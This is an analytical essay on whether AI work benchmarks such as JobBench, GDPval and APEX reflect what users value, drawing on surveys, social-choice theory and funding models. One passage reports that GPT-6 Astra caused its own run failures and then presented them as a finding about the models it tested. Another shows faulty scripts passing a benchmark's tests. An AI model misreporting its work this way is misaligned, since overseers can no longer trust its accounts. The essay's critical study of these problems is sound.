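JobBench's easy set covers the same occupations as its main set, but its tasks have fewer conflicts between sources, require less output and don't need a web search. Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on the easy set. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher on GDPval than on JobBench's main set, so making the tasks easier would close about 60% to 70% of that gap.

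GPT-5.4's running times support this reading. It spent 16.4 minutes on a typical task in the main set, 2.4 times as long as on GDPval. That implies about 6.8 minutes for a GDPval task, close to the 6.4 minutes it took for one in the easy set. If running time is a fair guide to difficulty, the easy set and GDPval are about equally hard, and the remaining gap is 13 to 18 points.

Even that remainder may have little to do with what workers want, because JobBench's marking is stricter. If a chain has five criteria and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets credit for the whole chain only 59% of the time. A professional comparing two reports might overlook a single missed detail, or find the same fault in the human's version.

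Benchmark makers also adjust the difficulty of their tasks. Li and colleagues dropped any task if more than 90% of its marking scheme remained unmet across all their agents' attempts. This removed faulty tasks, but it may also have removed work that users wanted and no agent could do. The makers of APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work.

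The choice of benchmark may still affect which model looks best. Meta's September scorecard gives four models' results on JobBench and on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that rates models against one another. Claude Opus 5 came first and Muse Spark 1.3 second on both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat the older Muse Spark 1.2 on GDPval-AA but scored 16 points lower than it on JobBench.

The rank correlation is 0.8, but four models are too few for it to mean much, and two of them are versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% on JobBench with one set of supporting software tools and 30.6% with another, so some of the difference between companies' models may also come from how testers set them up.

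### Are the tasks too self-contained?

Brand and Burnham mainly criticize these benchmarks for leaving out too much of the setting in which people work. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the information the task needs. Office workers have to find the right files among many others, ask what a client meant and revise their work after comments. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, which probably makes it more realistic, but it doesn't have the model ask a client questions or revise its work after comments either.

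Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, and found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. They would expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

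Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) goes further and argues that GDPval has fallen short as an early sign of automation, because models matched professionals on it while AI's economic effects remained muted. This isn't strong evidence against the benchmark, since a model could be good at the work long before most companies use it. Patwardhan and colleagues had given the years or decades that electricity and computers took to spread through the economy as a reason to measure abilities directly.

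Epoch AI's tests on its own work are more informative. In early 2026 a researcher there gave AI agents three real tasks: rebuilding an interactive website, writing an article and publishing one online. None of the results was good enough to use. Epoch then extended this approach to a larger set of tasks that its staff do regularly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

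Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those pieces of work. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

Newer models didn't change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the top two on Epoch's index of general capability, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

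These results come from one research organisation, which also judged the work, and they don't show what share of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average low, even as AI takes on more of the job.

### Labelling the work that a benchmark represents

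To compare a benchmark with a blueprint, people need to know what work each item represents. A job title is too vague for this, since a lawyer may analyse evidence, advise a client and update a file in the same morning. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that benchmark makers publish a one-page record of four things:

- the work activity that the task represents
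- the materials, tools and role that the model gets, and the stage at which it starts
- what the finished work must contain for the next person to use it
- which parts of the finished work the score checks

For the first entry, Hua and colleagues grouped 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities found across occupations, such as analysis, inspection, record-keeping and advising. This label helps distinguish what the model does from the topic of the task. In one GDPval task, for example, the model has to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving someone a federal grant. They label the activity "design", even though the topic suggests inspection, because the model never assesses an applicant.

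The last two entries can reveal work that earns credit but isn't useful. In APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark for software engineering, one task is to write a script that uploads a list of users. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, including one that uploaded five made-up users, and all three passed every test. One extra check caught them. Work with altered data could pass 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type.

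Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap because the instructions required the correct data but the tests didn't check for it. They distinguish it from cases where a benchmark leaves out something it was never presented as testing. For example, a real grant office would need someone to sign and file the risk assessment, but GDPval isn't presented as testing that.

The record depends on judgement. When a second author filled in the 12 entries for three benchmarks, 7 matched the original completely and 5 matched partly. After the team clarified its definitions, a third author matched 10. The labels also don't show how much anyone cares about an activity. Analysis has 1,732 of the O\*NET statements and advising has 403, but these counts reflect how O\*NET describes jobs. A benchmark maker would still have to ask users how much weight to give each activity.

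### Do the new scores predict usefulness better?

A benchmark built from users' priorities would be worth its extra cost to a buyer if it predicted a model's usefulness at work better than a cheaper conventional test. The studies of GDPval and JobBench don't show that either benchmark does this. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time and money professionals might save by trying a model first and fixing its work, but only on GDPval's own tasks. Li and colleagues compared the two benchmarks' scores and running times, and warned against using JobBench to decide whether AI can replace workers. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

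A direct test would need a separate measure of usefulness, such as the share of each model's drafts that staff accept without changes. Let r₁ be the correlation of that measure with the new benchmark across models, r₂ its correlation with the conventional one, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks explain

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

of the variation in usefulness. Suppose r₁ is 0.8, r₂ is 0.75 and r₁₂ is 0.9. The conventional benchmark explains 56% of the variation by itself, and the two together explain 64%. The new benchmark would therefore add about 8 percentage points, which could help a buyer choosing between close competitors.

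An improvement of that size would be hard to confirm. Researchers would need about 230 models to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.75, using a standard method for comparing two correlations from the same sample. They would need far fewer if the conventional benchmark were a much worse guide, but the half-dozen models a company might consider would rarely be enough.

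## Should benchmarks follow users' rankings at all?

A benchmark should follow users' rankings if its makers present the score as a guide to how useful a model will be to those users. There can be good reasons for other benchmarks to test things that few people ask for, such as advanced mathematics or help with building weapons. But those reasons rarely justify having no test for a task that many people care about.

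### The case for following users

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that many standard benchmarks test solving maths problems or answering complex scientific questions, which very few people use language models to do. Developers who work to raise these scores are therefore improving something few people care about. Reiter makes an exception for programming, though even the best programming benchmarks cover only part of the job.

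Reiter works on AI for patients, where models have repeatedly produced upsetting or inappropriate text. Reiter tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotional sensitivity, and thinks the reasoning behind such refusals is circular: few people want these benchmarks, so the field treats the ability as unimportant, and then even fewer people want to build them. The post gives no usage figures, and students who check their maths homework with a chatbot are an obvious counterexample. But this circular reasoning could keep a task untested however many people need it.

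The argument assumes that developers work on whatever benchmarks reward. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, made the same assumption and calculated how much weight each task should then get. For a single task, the best weight is

v = x·w / (x + r·s)

where w is the value to society of better performance, x is how much the developer's effort improves performance, s is the noise in the score, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If the score has no noise, v equals w. The weight should then simply follow the task's value, even if the task is hard to improve, because the developer already takes the cost into account.

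Noise can mean that a less valuable task should get more weight. Suppose one task has a value of 10 but is hard to improve and hard to measure (x is 1 and r·s is 4), while another has a value of 4 but is easier to improve and measure (x is 4 and r·s is 1). The best weights are 2 for the first task and 3.2 for the second.

Haupt and colleagues also used workers' ratings from the WORKBank survey to judge items from older tests, including MMLU. A language model matched each item to O\*NET work activities. For each of the 52 maths items, they found a general-knowledge item that matched activities where workers wanted AI more, both to do the work and to help with it. This supports Reiter's view of maths tests, but only with respect to what workers want. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings leave out consumers, students, risks to other people and long-run innovation.

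### The value of one more benchmark

Even researchers who cared only about users' priorities should build the benchmark that would add the most to what people already know, so the most important task shouldn't always get the most benchmarks.

Suppose a hospital divides 100 points of importance among three tasks. Each new benchmark for a task removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty about how well models do that task. The share is 95% for visit notes because they are very similar, 70% for prescriptions, and 30% for patients' messages because they vary a lot. A benchmark's value is the task's importance multiplied by the share of the original uncertainty that the benchmark removes.

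| Task | Importance | Value of first benchmark | Second | Third | Best use of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | 50 | 47.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Checking prescriptions | 30 | 21.0 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Answering patients' messages | 20 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3 |

If the hospital can afford six benchmarks, it should choose the six highest values in the table, which gives one benchmark for notes, two for prescriptions and three for messages. The rank correlation between importance and the number of benchmarks is −1, even though no other allocation would be better. If every benchmark instead removed half of the remaining uncertainty about its task, the best allocation would be three for notes, two for prescriptions and one for messages, and the correlation would be 1. We therefore can't conclude from a weak or negative correlation alone that researchers have neglected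 users.

A benchmark's value also depends on which others exist. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) builds a small set of tests one at a time. It scores each candidate by multiplying how widely models' scores on it vary by the share of that variation that the chosen tests can't already predict. Even a test that would be essential on its own can add nothing if the set already includes a close substitute. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that scores on 133 benchmarks overlap so much that a few can be used to estimate many of the rest.

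Health funders also consider more than need. Gillum and colleagues note that an official review of NIH priorities recommended weighing scientific opportunity and a varied portfolio as well as the burden of disease.

But this argument justifies a weak correlation much better than it justifies a complete lack of tests. In the example, every task gets at least one benchmark, because the first one for a task adds the most. Having no benchmark for a widely valued task would make sense if other tests already predicted performance on it, or if a test would cost more than it was worth. Researchers who rely on either reason should provide evidence for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists the social value of one more hard test item among the field's unanswered questions, so nobody can yet show that the present allocation is close to the best one.

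### Work that pays off elsewhere

People can benefit from a task that they would never ask a chatbot to do. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Chatbot users surveyed a few years earlier would probably have ranked research mathematics near the bottom.

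These results show that an ability few users ask for can be valuable, but not how much the maths benchmarks contributed or whether the same models also became better at what most people want.

In medicine, research on one disease can help treat others. HIV gets far more NIH money than its share of the disease burden would suggest, but Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV drugs led to similar treatments for hepatitis C, and that the research also taught scientists about the immune system. They leave open whether such benefits explain the funding, and still regard the mismatch between funding and burden as inefficient.

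An AI's skill at mathematics may carry over to some tasks much more than others. A computer can check a formal proof more definitively than it can judge whether a message to a frightened patient is kind and clear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

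A growing gap doesn't rule out carry-over, because performance on open-ended tasks could also be improving, but more slowly. It does mean that success in mathematics is weak evidence about emotional sensitivity or management. A researcher who commented on Reiter's post described a possible way to predict performance on new tasks by labelling existing test items with the mental abilities they require. Reiter replied that the tasks still seemed artificial, and the commenter agreed that someone needed to check the predictions against real tasks.

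Benchmark makers who defend a test by its wider benefits could name in advance the other tasks they expect to improve, then check whether models that gain on the benchmark also gain on those tasks.

### Uses that people haven't met

Users can't rank a use of AI that hasn't occurred to them. WORKBank's ratings, for example, cover only tasks that workers already did. A benchmark that followed such ratings exactly would mostly reward developers for automating today's jobs.

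However, people often know a lot about their problems even if they can't imagine the solution. A doctor who has never heard of an AI note-taker can still say that paperwork takes up every evening. Surveys can therefore ask about delays, mistakes and unmet needs, as well as which tasks people want to hand over to AI. Researchers can also let people try a new system before asking how much it matters to them, and repeat the survey as the technology changes.

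Some uses will still surprise everyone, which is a good reason to spend part of a research budget on tasks that no survey supports, while still considering surveys when spending the rest.

### Rare and severe harm

Users' rankings can give too little weight to harm to other people. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them uses it to cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year. But nearly all users have no such plans, so a survey about what they want from a chatbot probably wouldn't reveal the risk.

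Even a count of total harm may not match what people think is most important. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* compares back and neck pain, which caused 3.37% of the world's disease burden in 2019, with malaria and tuberculosis, which together caused 3.8%. Funding research in proportion to burden would give the two groups nearly equal amounts, although back pain doesn't kill people directly. Some philosophers would give extra weight to the people who are worst off, but they then have to decide how much.

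One answer is to ask everyone who might be harmed, not only users. That would help with privacy or pollution, which people can judge from experience. It would help less with engineered diseases, because most people can't estimate how likely they are, and the public and specialists already put different risks first. It would be sensible for specialists to estimate how likely each harm is, while the public has a say in how bad it would be. Specialists shouldn't decide both, since they may overrate the risks they study.

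Tests for a severe harm need to be good enough to detect the danger, which may take one difficult test or twenty. Their number doesn't need to be proportional to how highly anyone ranks that harm.

### When groups disagree

"Follow the users" is incomplete advice if users want different things. Suppose three groups at the hospital, equally important, rank the same three tasks:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
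|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Visit notes | Prescriptions | Messages |
| Patients | Prescriptions | Messages | Visit notes |
| Managers | Messages | Visit notes | Prescriptions |

Two of the three groups rank notes above prescriptions, two rank prescriptions above messages, and two rank messages above notes. Majority voting therefore can't settle which task the hospital should put first, because whichever it chooses, most groups would prefer another.

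The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that Arrow wanted a method of combining rankings to meet:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a consistent order.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's order does too.
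- No one person's preferences always decide the result.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options and at least two people, no method meets all of these conditions.

Each way around the theorem has a drawback. The hospital could give points for each place in a ranking and add them up. The order of two tasks would then depend partly on where people put the others, so a group could help its favourite by dishonestly ranking a rival last. Or the hospital could ask people to grade each task and compare the middle grades, which works only if "very important" means much the same to everyone. It could also have each group divide 100 points among the tasks, but adding up those points assumes that a doctor's point should count as much as a patient's, which may be fair but is a moral choice.

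Majority voting can't produce a circular ranking if an odd number of voters each have a favourite point on the same scale and like options less the further they are from it. For example, three people might rank porridge temperatures this way. Discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern, which is one argument for workshops like those of the James Lind Alliance.

Nobody seems to have checked how often users' rankings of AI tasks form circles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found circles in a related problem, comparing 23 language models with measures such as accuracy and speed as the "voters". On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on most measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on most, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most.

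Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they had searched many sets of three measures. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, the rankings followed the single-scale pattern in every subject.

Arrow's theorem matters most when a benchmark must produce one overall ranking. Benchmark makers can often avoid that by publishing a score for each task and letting doctors, patients and managers apply their own weights. Funders have a harder time because they must divide one budget. They can give each group something, but they still have to decide how much each group counts.

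### Counting people or counting groups

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, faced this choice with about 6,500 languages. They could count every speaker equally, which favours Mandarin, or every language equally, which gives as much weight to one with a few hundred speakers. Their formula allows anything in between. If n is the number of people who speak a language, its share of demand is

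d = n^τ / (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

When the exponent τ is 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers. When τ is 0, all languages count the same.

They multiplied each language's share of demand by its utility u, meaning how well the technology works in that language compared with the best possible result. Adding up these products gives the share of global demand that the technology meets. Perfecting the technology for one language would therefore add d·(1 − u). Here is an invented example, in which language A has 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.95, and language B has 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.2:

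| τ | A's share of demand | B's share of demand | Gain from perfecting A | Gain from perfecting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.050 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.045 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.025 | 0.400 |

If speakers count equally, A should come first, even though its technology is already good. At a τ of 0.5, B should come first despite its much smaller share of the demand, because its technology has much more room to improve.

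Blasi and colleagues found the same kind of shift in real data. Weighting languages by their number of speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, while weighting all languages equally favoured small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. A compromise between the two favoured Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba. The method is still useful, although the particular lists are probably out of date because language technology has changed so much since then.

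A funder could use the same formula to divide a benchmark budget between groups of users, such as office workers and people with a rare disease. The funder can't determine the right τ by measurement, but can try several values. A task that ranks near the top at all the values tried is a safe choice.

The number of papers on a language depended more closely on its speakers' economic output than on how many speakers it had, so researchers seem to have weighted neither people nor languages equally.

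### Who gets to decide

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that the main problem with benchmarks is who has power over them. They apply the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five forms of oppression, and find four of them in AI benchmarking:

- Exploitation, when many researchers work to improve scores but large companies get most of the benefit.
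- Marginalisation, when people without enough money or computing power can't take part.
- Powerlessness, when researchers and users have to accept scores whose terms they can't change.
- Cultural imperialism, when the standards of one group, often Western and English-speaking, pass for neutral ones.

As an example of companies' influence, they cite FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems built by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, but neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly with a FrontierMath result.

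On this view, a survey of users isn't enough if a company still writes the questions, decides whose answers count and owns the results. Branford and Kraft make a similar complaint about sites where the public votes on models' answers, because companies can use the votes as free labour. They want communities to run their own local evaluations, and regulators to provide places where people can debate the standards and challenge decisions.

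Branford and Kraft's paper is a philosophical argument that doesn't test whether local evaluations would lead to better models or fairer decisions. Such evaluations would make it harder to compare models across places, and the communities with the least money would need help to pay for them. They go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and shut people out. Scores on hard maths tests rose before AI began to settle famous open problems, so at least some of those tests were measuring something real.

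Their account of responsibility is more persuasive. They think most people in the field mean well and nobody set out to create the present system. But the largest companies have the power to change it, so they have a greater duty to do so than a graduate student who needs a publishable score.

### Which benchmarks owe users a match

Whether a benchmark should match users' priorities depends mainly on what people claim its score measures. If a company advertises a benchmark as a measure of how useful its model is to office workers, the weights should reflect office workers' priorities. If a public agency uses a benchmark to choose a system for a hospital, patients' priorities should count alongside the staff's.

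If a test covers a narrow skill, such as fixing Python bugs, its makers' only duty to users is to name it accurately. Makers of a test meant to advance research, such as one in advanced mathematics, should explain who might eventually benefit. Tests for severe harms should cover the dangers that specialists consider plausible, even if no user has asked about them.

No single benchmark maker has to fill every gap in the field, but large developers and public funders pay for enough tests to influence which tasks the field covers. Before they pay for another programming benchmark, they could pay for a good test of each widely valued task that lacks one.
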